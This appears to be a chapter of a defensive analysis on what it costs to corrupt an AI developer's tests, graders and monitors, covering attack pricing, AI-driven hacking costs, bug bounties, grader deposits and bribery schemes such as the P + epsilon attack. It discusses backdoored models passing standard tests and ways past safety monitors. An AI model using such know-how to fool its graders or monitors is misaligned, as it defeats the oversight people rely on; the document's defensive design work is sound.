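Even a careful measurement of what one attack costs therefore doesn't show what it would cost to corrupt the whole pipeline. The $2.20 defence against dishonest votes would not protect against the submission of extra models. Fleisig and colleagues knew of no existing protection against that or against skewed prompts. They propose giving less weight to results among low-ranked models, which in their tests cut the largest gain from extra models from 15 places to eight but slightly raised the average gain, from 2.74 to 2.81 places.

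Suppose the operator of a ranking prices four methods, again with invented figures:

| Method | Attacker's cost |
|---|---|
| Submitting models that distort the scores | $40,000 |
| Buying a stolen administrator login | $60,000 |
| Bribing an employee | $150,000 |
| Dishonest votes | $300,000 |

C is $40,000, the cost of the cheapest attack, so doubling the cost of dishonest votes would not change it. The operator should first tighten its rules on submitting models, but only the first $20,000 this adds to the attacker's cost will raise C, because beyond that point the stolen login is cheaper. Raising C to $150,000 requires fixing both the submission rules and the login weakness. Raising it further also requires making bribes more expensive, which depends on how the operator pays and supervises its staff. Each further increase in C therefore tends to require work against more attack methods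 at once.

If an attacker must get past both a login check and a human reviewer, the costs of defeating them add up, unless the same trick defeats both. If getting past either one is enough, only the cheaper counts. Cost estimates should also cover combinations of attacks. In Fleisig and colleagues' tests, neither skewed prompts nor extra models alone raised any model by more than 15 places, but the two together raised one by 45.

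The cheapest attack may also bypass the pipeline that the developer is trying to protect. A developer could secure its test questions, grading code and results and still get a false pass because someone had poisoned the training data months earlier. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, standard tests worked properly but did not reveal the backdoor in the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models, which averaged 58.5 per cent, against 58.3 per cent for a clean one.

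Any list of paths will be incomplete, and a missing path can only make the true C lower than the estimate. A developer can look for missing paths by hiring testers or offering bounties. Bounties also give some evidence of a path's price.

### How AI lowers the cost of attack

AI is replacing some of the skilled labour that used to account for much of the cost of breaking into a network. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) describes tests of the two OpenAI models on the institute's hardest simulated company network, which had strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both models compromised the network without human help in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168.

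That is well below the $1,000 budget of RAND's weakest class of attacker. But it is not what a member of the public would pay to break into a real company, because the testers had switched off the models' cybersecurity safeguards and a set-up error gave the models a head start. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) also notes that no security team was watching.

The speed of the change may matter more than the $168. In April 2026, a model had only just completed the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended network for the first time. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded on the harder simulation. A developer that measured its cost of corruption in the spring would have a badly outdated figure by December.

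Safeguards offer less protection once similar abilities appear in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without supervision. In July, the AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the leading closed ones. If that gap holds, an open model could match GPT-6.2 Astra by about the middle of 2027. However, the institute warned that open models might not catch up with the latest jumps in ability at the same pace.

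Open models can also be far cheaper. On tasks that both models solved every time, the institute paid $12.50 per task for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and estimated $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, released about five months later, a fall of 98 per cent. For another pair of models, the cost fell less, from $15.17 to $6.12. A low price per attempt can mislead if the model doesn't finish the task. A full run on the older simulated network cost about $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, but the model got only part of the way through.

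AI can also reduce the cost of finding new kinds of attack. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses*, from July 2026, reports an attack on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures. These signatures show that nobody has altered a file, so a developer might use them to protect test results or logs. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found a weakness in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the expected work to recover a key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million.

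No deployed system used HAWK, and its larger versions remain impractical to break. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), an outside commentary, adds that the attack extended well-known tools and that the demonstration targeted a weakened challenge version. Neither point offers much reassurance that such flaws are expensive to find. If old tools and $100,000 can uncover a flaw that experts missed, other trusted methods may have flaws that are just as cheap to find. An attacker could also spread the $100,000 over many victims by reusing the flaw.

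Defenders can run attacks at the same prices. The HAWK researchers found the flaw before anyone depended on the scheme, and a developer can use AI to attack its own pipeline before each release. Failed attempts give the developer only limited evidence, however. If n independent attempts all fail, the true chance of success per attempt is probably below 3/n, because at 3/n all of them would fail only about 5 per cent of the time. If each attempt costs c, an attacker should then expect to pay at least nc/3 per success.

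For example, 100 failed runs at $168 each would cost the developer $16,800 and suggest that a successful attack costs at least $5,600. The developer generally has to spend about three times the attack cost it wants to demonstrate. It can afford this when the attacker would gain $50,000, but hardly when the gain is $50 million. The result applies only to the model and method tested, so a new model may require another round of tests.

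### What the prices leave out

Most of these prices cover little besides computing. Huang and colleagues' $440 paid for sample answers from AI models, but not for the time of the people who designed the attack. Anthropic's researchers spent about another $100,000 on a second attack, against a weakened version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. The model found the attack in about a week, and two researchers then took nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. The HAWK attack was easier to check because they could run it. An attacker who rigs a ranking can also see whether it has moved, but one who poisons training data may wait months to learn whether the documents had any effect.

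AI is lowering the skill requirement too. The person who guided the HAWK work had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in that branch of cryptography. An attacker still needs to know what to ask for and how to use the answer, and the price of computing doesn't include that knowledge.

Failed attempts and legal risk can be worked into the estimate. Let c be the cost of an attempt, p its chance of success, q the chance that the attempt gets the attacker caught, and F what getting caught would cost, including prison and lost income. An attempt is worthwhile only if the gain exceeds

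(c + qF) ÷ p.

Suppose an attempt costs $168 and has a 10 per cent chance of success against a defended network. The attacker also has a 5 per cent chance of being caught, which would be as bad for them as losing $500,000. Apart from the $168, these figures are invented. The attack pays only if success would gain the attacker more than about $252,000, and almost all of that threshold comes from the risk of punishment. For an attacker in a country that won't prosecute, the loss from being caught may be close to zero, which would lower the threshold to about $1,680.

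Corrupting the same pipeline can thus cost one attacker 150 times as much as another. A developer should estimate C separately for each kind of attacker and compare it with that attacker's gain. An average across attackers could make the pipeline look safe even if the attacker with the least to fear would still profit from corrupting it.

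## Using bounties to find the price of an attack

A developer that can't calculate the cost of an attack can estimate it by offering a bounty for flaws in its pipeline. If skilled people search without success, the flaws are probably expensive to find. Schechter (2002), in *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, proposed measuring the security of software this way. He defined the cost to break a system as the lowest expected cost for anyone to find and exploit a flaw in it. The cost of corruption, C, is broader because it also covers bribery and the risk of punishment.

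### What an unclaimed reward shows

In Schechter's scheme, a system's owner offers the same reward, B, for every new flaw and repairs each reported flaw until the reports stop. Anyone who could find another flaw for less than B would make money by reporting it. If nobody reports one, finding one probably costs more than B.

A purchase instead sets a ceiling on the cost of an attack. If a tester sells the owner a working exploit for $20,000, a criminal could have bought it for the same amount, so breaking the system cost at most $20,000. Criminal sales also set a ceiling. Financial Cryptography's *The Market Price of a Vulnerability* (2006) discusses a Microsoft Windows exploit that Russian hackers sold to anyone for $4,000. Developing it may have cost much more, but the sellers could spread that cost over many buyers, and each buyer needed only $4,000.

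The reward a searcher can count on is smaller than the advertised one, because the owner may reject the report or someone else may file it first. If a is the chance that the owner accepts and pays, and f is the chance of being first, searching is worthwhile only when the average cost of finding a flaw is below

a × f × B.

With a $100,000 bounty, an 80 per cent chance of acceptance and an even chance of being first (all invented figures), the expected payout for finding a flaw is $40,000. If the bounty goes unclaimed, that is evidence that a flaw costs more than $40,000 to find, a much lower minimum than the advertised $100,000.

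### Other reasons for silence

An unclaimed bounty may mean that nobody capable has looked. Anyone can probe a public ranking, but few outsiders see a developer's private grading code. A developer can check whether capable people are looking by planting a flaw of known difficulty in the copy it gives to searchers. If a hired tester found the planted flaw for $2,000 and no bounty hunter reports it in three months, the developer can infer very little from the lack of reports about other flaws. The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Bug Bounties Are Not Security*, considers bounties a reasonable addition to hired testers but no substitute for them. OpenAI uses both, and in November 2026 it announced improvements to its bounty programme alongside a plan for researchers from the security firm Cathedral to attack its systems.

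A bounty's rules may also exclude the cheapest attack. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* forbids researchers from tricking its employees or contractors and excludes people who live in countries under US sanctions. Both are sensible legal precautions, but a lack of reports under such rules is no evidence about the price of deceiving a contractor, and some of the most capable searchers may be in the excluded countries.

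Slow or uncertain payment also deters searchers. The size of a reward usually depends on how severe the flaw is, and finders and owners often disagree about that. According to figures in KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's Claude rated 91.5 per cent of a set of flaws as critical or high, while the software's maintainers put the share at 51.3 per cent. A searcher who expects an argument or a six-month wait will value a $50,000 reward at much less than that.

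Finally, another buyer, such as a broker, may pay more for a flaw than the developer offers. If the finder sells to that buyer, the bounty goes unclaimed, and the developer cannot distinguish this from a system with no flaws that are affordable to find.

### What flaws sell for

In 2006, Rainer Böhme, a researcher in the economics of security, compared four kinds of market in flaws. Bug challenges are bounties of the kind Schechter proposed. Brokers buy flaws and pass the information to customers. iDefense was an early broker, and *Market for Software Vulnerabilities* (Kannan and Telang, 2005) compared it with free public reporting. Exploit derivatives are contracts that pay out if someone reveals a flaw in a named product by a set date. The fourth kind is cyber-insurance.

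These markets measure different things. If a contract that pays $100 trades at $15, traders think there is roughly a 15 per cent chance that a flaw will come to light. An insurance premium reflects the insurer's estimate of expected loss, which the loss-minimising rule requires. The useful prices for the deterrence rule are those of bounties and brokers, because they bear directly on what an attacker would have to spend.

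OpenAI raised its bug bounty rewards in November 2026. It now pays up to $30,000 for critical flaws in its main products and up to $100,000 for exceptional ones, according to Schock (2026), in *OpenAI zahlt Sicherheitsforschern deutlich mehr*. Bonuses can bring the total to $172,000, as Pogorelec (2026) reports in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*. People who had reported a flaw in the previous 30 days received the difference between the old and new rewards.

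Some prices in the table are older and may have changed. The Anthropic reward is for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets a model to answer a wide range of forbidden questions, which is a failure of safeguards. Crowdfense is a broker that buys exploits.

| Buyer | What it pays for | Top price | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A universal jailbreak | $25,000 | May 2025 |
| Google | Flaws in its open-source software | $31,337 | October 2026 |
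| OpenAI | Exceptional security flaws | $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses | November 2026 |
| Apple | Attacks comparable to commercial spyware | $2 million before bonuses | October 2025 |
| Crowdfense | Ways to break into an iPhone | $5 million–$7 million | April 2024 |

In decentralised finance, where programs on a blockchain hold customers' money, bounties are often a share of the funds at risk, typically 10 per cent.

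The broker offered several times as much as Apple for an attack on the same phone. Brokers' customers want a flaw to stay open, while Apple wants to fix it. None of these prices is for a false test score or a silenced monitor, so a developer can't take C directly from them. OpenAI's top reward is also far below some of the possible gains estimated earlier, such as that from first place in a public ranking.

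### Does a bounty have to match the attacker's gain?

A bounty usually doesn't have to match an attacker's gain to persuade someone to report a flaw. In an invented example, a searcher finds a way past a fraud monitor that would earn a criminal $1 million. The searcher has no fraud operation but could sell the method for $150,000, with a 10 per cent chance of an arrest that would be as bad as losing $500,000. The illegal sale is then worth $100,000 to the searcher, so any prompt and reliable bounty above that is the better offer, even though $100,000 is only a tenth of the criminal's gain. Many people would accept much less to stay within the law, and a public report can also help a career.

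A bounty has to be much larger to show that a pipeline meets the deterrence rule. A criminal who wants to exploit a flaw compares the cost of finding it with the $1 million the attack would bring in, whatever the bounty is. If a $100,000 bounty goes unclaimed, the flaw might still cost only $150,000 to find, which would make the attack very profitable.

The developer can subtract the attacker's expected punishment, since that is part of C. If a successful attack carries an expected punishment of $250,000, searchers' expected reward must reach $750,000. With the acceptance and competition figures used earlier, the advertised bounty would have to be almost $1.9 million. The developer would subtract nothing for a state that does not fear prosecution.

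A large bounty can still be cheap, because the developer pays only when someone finds a flaw. Proving a minimum attack cost with hired attempts, by contrast, takes about three times that cost, as the previous section explained. The developer does need enough money in reserve to pay several bounty claims. Bounty hunters also make it more likely that someone will find and close a flaw while a criminal is still using it, which lowers the profit from corruption, P.

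### Attackers and bounty hunters with the same AI

*AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation* (Gervais and Zhou, 2025) describes A1, a system that uses a language model to search for attacks on smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold and move money automatically. A1 gives the model six tools for reading a contract and testing attacks on a copy of the blockchain. If an attack fails, the model is told what went wrong and can try again, up to five attempts in all. An attack counts as a success only if it ends with more money than it started with.

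Gervais and Zhou tested six models on 36 contracts that real attackers had already exploited, running each model twice on each contract. At least one run succeeded on 26 of the contracts. The successful attacks could have taken $9.33 million, although one contract accounted for $8.59 million. All 432 runs together cost $335. The models may have remembered a few of the attacks from their training data, but they also succeeded on five that took place after some models' training data ended.

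The study then compares an attacker with a bounty hunter who has the same tools. Each scan costs $3, one contract in 1,000 has an exploitable flaw, and each side has an even chance of reaching it first. If the flaw is worth V, the attacker's expected profit per scan is

0.001 × V/2 − $3,

which is zero when V is $6,000. The bounty hunter receives only 10 per cent of V, so the expected profit is

0.001 × 0.1V/2 − $3,

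which is zero when V is $60,000. Contracts with flaws worth between $6,000 and $60,000 are therefore profitable for attackers to scan but not for bounty hunters.

The tenfold gap comes entirely from the 10 per cent bounty. A 50 per cent bounty would reduce the hunter's break-even value to $12,000. Cheaper scanning lowers both break-even values by the same proportion, so the ratio stays at ten. A reader's comment on Schneier's *AIs Exploiting Smart Contracts* (2025) quotes an average cost of $1.22 per scan from later research by Anthropic, which also found that the simulated revenue from AI attacks on smart contracts had doubled about every 1.3 months over a year. At $1.22 per scan, the break-even value falls to $2,440 for the attacker and $24,400 for the hunter.

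Gervais and Zhou also point out that the gap widens over time. An attacker who steals $100,000 can pay for about 33,000 more scans, while a hunter who earns a $10,000 bounty on the same flaw can pay for about 3,300.

However, the model leaves out punishment and the cost of having people check the results. If each theft carried an expected punishment of $54,000, the attacker would also break even at $60,000. The model's defenders are freelancers paid through bounties, whereas the owner of a contract stands to save all of V. An owner that scans its own code before release doesn't have to race anyone, so on the same assumptions it breaks even at only $3,000. This is a good reason for an AI developer to search its own tests and monitors first and use bounties to find what it missed.

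Starting the search early also matters. For the best model in the study, the estimated chance of producing a working exploit before the real attack was 46.5 per cent if the search began as soon as the flaw appeared, and 21 per cent if it began a week later.

### When reports outrun repairs

An unclaimed reward is evidence of security only if the owner has fixed every flaw it already knows about. AI has made this much harder. In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to its models to find flaws in important software. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws its models find in open-source projects. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reported an analysis of the November ledger by Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck, who counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that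 Anthropic had reported to maintainers. Since September, the ledger had gained 4,613 entries but only 15 fixes.

The figure of 217 understates the number of patched flaws. Anthropic's dashboard (2026) shows 629 patched out of 5,087 reported, a higher count because it includes fixes by maintainers who never replied to the report. KIberblick, which compared the two counts, notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data. Even by Anthropic's count, only about 12 per cent of the reported flaws have a patch, though many of the reports are recent and more patches will presumably follow.

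Checking reports is slow too. By November, Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws, of which outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 94 per cent of those reviewed. Maintainers can find that a smaller share of the reports they receive are valid, partly because Anthropic now sends some without outside review. The developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 reports from Anthropic, confirmed six as low-severity flaws and had yet to assess nine, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

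AI can't yet write the repairs reliably. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two leading models to patch six serious flaws under a range of conditions. The models seldom repaired a flaw completely. They often closed only some of the routes an attacker could use, and sometimes changed how the software behaved.

A backlog makes the latest bounty a less reliable estimate of C, because an attacker may independently find a flaw that the owner knows about but hasn't fixed. C could then be far below the bounty. This seems to be a real danger, since the number of duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose from two to 1,670 in two months. According to VulnCheck, the longer a finding waits, the more likely someone else is to find the same flaw.

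The other problem is the cost of checking bad reports. If each report takes three hours to check at $100 an hour and one in 20 is valid (these figures are also invented), the developer spends $6,000 on checking for every real flaw, before paying any reward. In October 2026, Google suspended its open-source bounty until 2027, explaining that automated submissions had risen sharply, "the vast majority of which are not valid" (Poireault, 2026, *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*).

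### Writing a bounty for a test, grader or monitor

The best protection against bad reports is a definition of success that a program can check before a person reads the report. This is easy for smart contracts because an attack either takes money or doesn't. Oversight pipelines need a definition that can be checked in a similar way.

| Target | What the searcher must show | How the developer can check |
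|---|---|---|
| Test | A model that passes without having the ability, or fails despite having it | Compare the result with new questions of the same difficulty |
| Grader | A method that earns high rewards without doing the task | Apply it to 20 new tasks and have experts judge the answers blind |
| Monitor | A way to carry out a listed forbidden action without an alert | Repeat it 20 times on an isolated copy, using a harmless substitute for the action |

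Any monitor misses something occasionally, so one success is weak evidence that an attack method works. The developer might reasonably pay only when a method gets past the monitor in at least five of 20 new trials. If the monitor normally misses 2 per cent of such actions, this would happen by luck only about once in 26,000 sets of trials. The developer should also pay only once for each underlying weakness, or searchers will submit the same trick many times in different wordings.

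The developer shouldn't be the only judge of reports, because rejecting a valid one saves it the reward and accepting one may delay a release. An outside evaluator could hold the money and decide within a fixed time, such as two weeks. Searchers may also worry that the developer will quietly repair the flaw and deny having learned of it from them. Anthropic's ledger includes a hash of each finding, a digital fingerprint that people can later check against the full details. A searcher could publish a hash before sending a report, which would prove what they knew and when.

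Schechter wanted to accept anonymous reports, so that someone who had bought a flaw elsewhere could turn it in for the higher reward. For an oversight pipeline, complete anonymity is risky because an employee could plant a flaw and have a friend claim the bounty. The evaluator could keep the searcher's name from the developer but verify the searcher's identity before paying, and investigate who introduced the flaw.

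The reward should start low and rise. Schechter reasoned that a fixed reward set too high makes the owner overpay for many easy flaws. If the reward rises gradually, the person who can find a flaw most cheaply can't wait long for a higher reward, because someone else will soon find it worthwhile to search. Ozment's *Bug Auctions* treats this as an auction and uses auction theory to improve its design and protect it from manipulation.

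For example, a bounty might start at $5,000 and rise by 25 per cent a week. One searcher can find a flaw for $20,000 and the next cheapest needs $32,000. The reward first exceeds $20,000 after seven weeks, when it reaches about $23,800. The first searcher could wait another week for $29,800, but a week later the reward would be $37,300 and the second searcher could claim it. The developer therefore pays between $23,800 and $29,800 and learns roughly what the flaw cost to find. The method works less well with only a few searchers, since they could agree to wait and share a larger reward.

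After each repair, the developer could restart at about half the last price paid, in case the repair introduced a flaw that is cheaper to find. It should not raise the price while valid reports are waiting for a fix, because a higher reward would only lengthen the queue. Otherwise, the price can rise until it reaches the level the deterrence rule requires, or until a further increase would cost more than the losses it is likely to prevent. A major change to the pipeline or the release of a much stronger AI model is a reason to start again from a low price, since either can make flaws cheaper to find.

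## Making checkers post deposits: what blockchains show

Bounties help a developer find flaws in a pipeline, but people still have to produce its results, and an attacker can pay them to lie. Requiring each checker to deposit money in advance makes lying more expensive, because the checker forfeits the deposit if someone shows that the result was false. Much of the experience with such deposits comes from blockchains, whose participants are often anonymous and therefore hard to sack or sue.

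### What it costs to keep strangers honest

A blockchain is a shared record, usually of payments, that many computers maintain together. In Bitcoin, the people who run these computers, called miners, compete to solve a puzzle by trial and error. About every ten minutes, one of them wins, adds a batch of payments (a block) to the record and collects a reward, which has averaged about $250,000 in recent years. If two versions of the record conflict, everyone adopts the one with more computing work behind it. Anyone with more computing power than all the honest miners together can therefore rewrite recent entries, for example by paying for goods and erasing the payment after delivery.

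Budish (2025), in *Trust at Scale*, uses three equations to work out how large the rewards must be to make such an attack unprofitable. The first describes free entry. Let N be the honest miners' computing power, c the cost of running one unit of it for the time it takes to add a block, and R the reward per block. New miners join as long as there is money to be made, so their costs rise until they use up the reward:

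N × c = R.

The second is the no-attack condition. An attacker brings A times as much computing power as the honest miners, with A greater than 1, and runs it for the time it takes to add t blocks. This must cost more than the attacker's gain, P:

A × t × N × c > P.

Since N × c equals R, the two combine into the third:

R > P ÷ (A × t).

In the main example in Budish's July 2024 draft, the cheapest attack uses 1.43 times the honest computing power for about 14 blocks, so A × t is about 20 and the reward must exceed 5 per cent of P. The attacker only has to pay once, but the reward is due every ten minutes for as long as the record exists, which adds up to more than seven times P every day. Preventing a $1 billion attack would cost about $2.6 trillion a year, and preventing a $40 billion attack would cost roughly the whole world's annual output.

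The rewards must grow in proportion to the gain from an attack, so if the gain grows a thousandfold, the rewards must too. The problem could be even worse, because a successful attacker also collects the rewards for the blocks in the new version of the chain. Under ideal conditions these would cover the entire cost of the attack, although Budish considers those conditions unrealistic.

Budish contrasts this with a bank. A robber has to get past the guards but also faces the police and the risk of prison, so the bank doesn't need enough guards to defeat every possible gang. The same police and courts also protect thousands of other businesses. Most of the cost of this system is fixed, and a threat of prison that deters a crime adds nothing to it. The United States spends about $300 billion a year on police, courts and prisons, far less than the $2.6 trillion that Bitcoin's method would need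 to prevent a single $1 billion theft.

An AI developer knows who its graders are and can sue them, so it is closer to the bank than to Bitcoin. The equations still show the risk of relying on fees alone. If a grader can lose only the fee for one report, the developer must make the fee for every report large enough to outweigh a bribe, including the many reports that nobody tries to corrupt.

### The case for paying less

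In *Corruption is the Path to Security* (2018), Mylovanov and Vohra responded to the first version of the argument, Budish's *The Economic Limits of Bitcoin and the Blockchain* (2018), and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In their model, people trade in pairs, and some of them are cheats. Anyone can pay to open accounts, and a random draw among the accounts decides who verifies a trade. A cheat who verifies their own trade gains u, and the honest partner loses a larger amount, v.

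Honest people therefore have their own reason to open accounts, since each one makes a cheat less likely to win the draw. If verifying pays nothing, honest people hold v/u times as many accounts as cheats. For example, if victims lose $200 for every $100 cheats gain, two-thirds of the accounts are honest. A fee for verifying attracts both groups, which pushes the honest share down towards half, so the best fee is zero.

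Mylovanov and Vohra note that this result fails if each extra account costs more than the last. Their derivation also varies all honest people's accounts together, which leaves out each person's temptation to let others do the checking. Honest people in the model can respond to the cheats, but Budish's attacker may finish within a few hours. Still, the model suggests a source of honest checking for AI. A developer's large customers would lose money from a false safety result, so some might rerun a test for little or no pay.

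### What a deposit adds

With A × t at 20, Bitcoin's $250,000 reward should deter only attacks worth up to $5 million. Budish suggests that Bitcoin may have escaped attack because an attacker would lose more than a few hours' running costs. Miners use specialised chips that are useless for anything else, worth about $12.5 billion in total. If an attack destroyed confidence in Bitcoin, the attacker's chips would be nearly worthless. He estimates that putting this capital at risk makes security about 2,500 times cheaper. But a collapse would also ruin honest owners, and someone who had bet on a fall in the price might attack to cause one.

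A deposit is meant to put a similar amount at risk without the collapse, because only the cheat loses money. *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus* (Budish, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden, 2024) shows when this is possible. Its main example is Ethereum, the most valuable blockchain after Bitcoin. Ethereum's participants lock up deposits and sign the blocks they approve, and a block needs signatures from holders of two-thirds of the deposits.

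Suppose 90 participants have equal deposits. Two conflicting blocks would need 60 signatures each, so at least 30 participants must have signed both. Honest participants never do that, and the pairs of signatures prove who cheated. If the attacker controls 55 of the 90, confiscating at least 30 deposits leaves the attacker with at most 25. The 35 honest participants then outnumber the attacker's and can restore the correct record.

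An attacker with 60 or more could block the confiscation and withdraw the money. Budish and colleagues proved that forfeiture can work below that level, but only if honest participants stay active, messages arrive within a known time and deposits stay locked for longer than an attack could last. If messages can take arbitrarily long, an attacker with a third of the deposits can escape punishment.

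Refusing to sign is harder to punish, because a silent participant may have lost their connection. According to Budish, a group large enough to block the two-thirds vote could halt Ethereum for a day at a cost of 0.09 per cent of the honest deposits. Likewise, a grader who wants to delay a rival's release could work slowly, and nobody could prove it was deliberate.

Deposits should also make it dangerous to look for accomplices, since the obvious way to do so on Ethereum is to sign a conflicting block, which is proof of cheating, and see who follows. *Too Late to Slash* (Chung and Liu-Zhang, 2026) describes a way around this. Would-be attackers use a program on the blockchain to register their interest, which does not prove cheating. If too few register by the deadline, no one attacks and no one loses a deposit. If enough register to control the record, they attack and keep any penalty out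 of the record until they have withdrawn their deposits. This works no matter how small the gain is compared with the deposits.

The construction is idealised and needs a very large coalition, but it shows a weakness that an AI developer can easily avoid. On Ethereum, the people who might forfeit deposits also run the system that confiscates them. A bank or law firm could hold graders' deposits instead, so that even a majority of graders could not control them.

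### Voting on facts for money

Blockchain deposits protect a record of payments, whereas AI evaluators report on the outside world. UMA, a service that settles disputed facts for programs on blockchains, is a closer comparison. Its best-known user is Polymarket, a site where people bet on events. Someone proposes an answer and posts a bond, typically $750. The answer stands if nobody challenges it within a set period, which *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) puts at between two hours and two days. If someone challenges it, holders of UMA's tokens vote.

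Challenges are rare. *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (Nechepurenko, 2026) reports 1,604 challenges and 159,447 proposals on Polymarket, a rate of about 1 per cent. More than half of the challenges studied in *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) arose because someone had proposed an answer too early.

UMA applies the deterrence rule explicitly, aiming to keep the cost of corrupting a vote above the profit from doing so. Its older documentation defines the cost as the price of 51 per cent of the voting tokens, and the profit as the total an attacker could gain from every contract that relies on the vote. All the tokens together must therefore be worth more than twice that profit. If the margin gets too small, UMA can raise its fees and use the money to buy and destroy tokens, which should raise the price of the rest.

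This calculation has several problems. An attacker who buys tokens still owns them afterwards and loses only as much as their price falls. If a controlling share costs $65 million and the attack lowers the price by 20 per cent (both figures are invented), the attacker loses $13 million. Existing holders may not need to buy any tokens. The threshold is now 65 per cent, and *SoK: Market Microstructure for Decentralized Prediction Markets* (2025) reports that the 13 largest wallets together held more than that. The five largest held 45.6 per cent.

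The estimate of an attacker's profit can also be too low. UMA's *Known Issues* describes contracts that use UMA's answers without registering, so the estimate leaves out their value. An AI developer has the same problem when investors or regulators rely on a test it designed only for its own use.

Liu and colleagues checked the rule against 3,029 disputed Polymarket questions, using the money still at stake on each one to estimate the attacker's gain. The gain exceeded the value of the tokens needed to control the vote for 24 of them, or less than 1 per cent. The rule therefore held for most questions, assuming a dishonest majority would lose its tokens. However, UMA penalises voters who disagree with the majority and has no independent check on the majority.

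### A bribe that may cost nothing

Rewarding agreement creates another weakness. Buterin (2015) describes it in *The P + epsilon Attack* and credits the idea to Andrew Miller. P is the voter's normal reward, and epsilon is a small extra amount. Suppose a model has failed a safety test, and each grader receives $100 for voting with the majority. An attacker promises $101 to anyone who votes "pass", but only if the majority votes "fail".

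| | Majority votes "fail" | Majority votes "pass" |
|---|---|---|
| Grader votes "fail" | $100 | $0 |
| Grader votes "pass" | $101, from the attacker | $100 |

Voting "pass" pays a grader more, whatever the grader expects the others to do. If all the graders vote for the higher payment, "pass" wins and the attacker owes nothing. The graders must believe that the attacker would pay if "pass" lost, so the attacker may need to lock the money in escrow. The plan also fails if enough graders care about telling the truth.

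Buterin's partial remedy is to require a large deposit from voters, which those in the minority forfeit. More is at stake when the vote is more evenly split. The promised bribe must then exceed the deposit, which makes the promise harder to fund, but a successful attacker still pays nothing.

UMA's documentation analyses a similar bribe and proposes that token holders respond by voting to raise the honest reward. They share a strong interest in doing so, because a corrupted vote could make their tokens worthless. But they would have to hear about the bribe in time, and a briber would presumably try to keep it secret.

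### The disputed Polymarket vote

Polymarket users had traded about $7 million on whether Ukraine would agree to a US minerals deal before April 2025. Ukraine had not officially agreed, but between 24 and 25 March the market's estimate of a "yes" rose from 9 to 100 per cent, and UMA's voters settled the question as "yes". The Block's *Polymarket says governance attack by UMA whale to hijack a bet's resolution* (2025) quotes a user who claimed that one person had cast 5 million votes, about 25 per cent of the total, from three accounts.

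"Yes" shares paid out $1 each, so $100,000 spent at 9 cents a share would have returned about $1.1 million. Users alleged that the large voter was among those who profited, but The Block's report did not identify the voter or establish what the voter held. The $7 million doesn't measure the voter's gain, because it counts every trade, including repeated sales of the same shares.

Polymarket called the situation unprecedented and promised to prevent a repeat, but refused refunds because it "wasn't a market failure". Liu and colleagues treat the case as a security failure because public evidence contradicted the result. The two sides disagree partly about what counts as the right answer. Under UMA's rules, the winning vote is the answer, so no separate standard required Polymarket to call it wrong. In 2026, The Block's *Polymarket probes suspected private key compromise of internal top-up wallet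 on Polygon* still described the manipulation as alleged.

A quarter of the votes was also well short of the 65 per cent needed, so many others must have voted "yes". They may have been accomplices, misread the question, or expected the large voter to win and voted with it to avoid the penalty for being in the minority. The last possibility is the most worrying for anyone designing a panel of graders, because it would let one large voter swing a result without bribing anybody.

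### Ten graders and a $5 million prize

In a hypothetical case, ten graders decide by majority whether a model passes a safety test, and a tie counts as a fail. A false pass is worth $5 million to an attacker, who needs six votes. If the graders are certain to forfeit their deposits for a false pass, six deposits must together exceed $5 million, so each grader must put up more than about $833,000.

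Suppose the developer sets the deposit at $850,000. If tying up money costs 10 per cent a year and each deposit stays locked for three months, the developer has to pay each grader about $21,000 in compensation, or $212,500 for all ten. Deterring the same bribe through fees alone would cost over $8 million per report. Deposits are much cheaper because honest graders get them back.

The required deposit is sensitive to the details of the scheme:

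| Change to the example | Minimum deposit per grader |
|---|---|
| None | $833,000 |
| A false pass comes to light only half the time | $1.67 million |
| The same deposits back 12 such decisions at once | $10 million |
| 101 graders vote instead of ten | $98,000 |
| A gain cap limits the prize to $500,000 | $83,000 |

Few professional graders of AI answers could post an $850,000 deposit, and a small evaluation firm might struggle to find $8.5 million for a panel of ten. If only wealthy firms can take part, the developer may end up with a handful of evaluators who depend on it for business. An insurer could post the deposits instead, but a dishonest grader would then lose only what the insurer could recover from them. Adding graders lowers each deposit, but with a panel of 101, the developer has to pay 101 people to examine the same evidence.

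Capping the gain looks more practical. The developer could first release the model to a small group of customers and require a second panel's approval before releasing it more widely. If this kept the value of any one false pass below $500,000, more firms and some individuals could afford the deposits, which would be $83,000.

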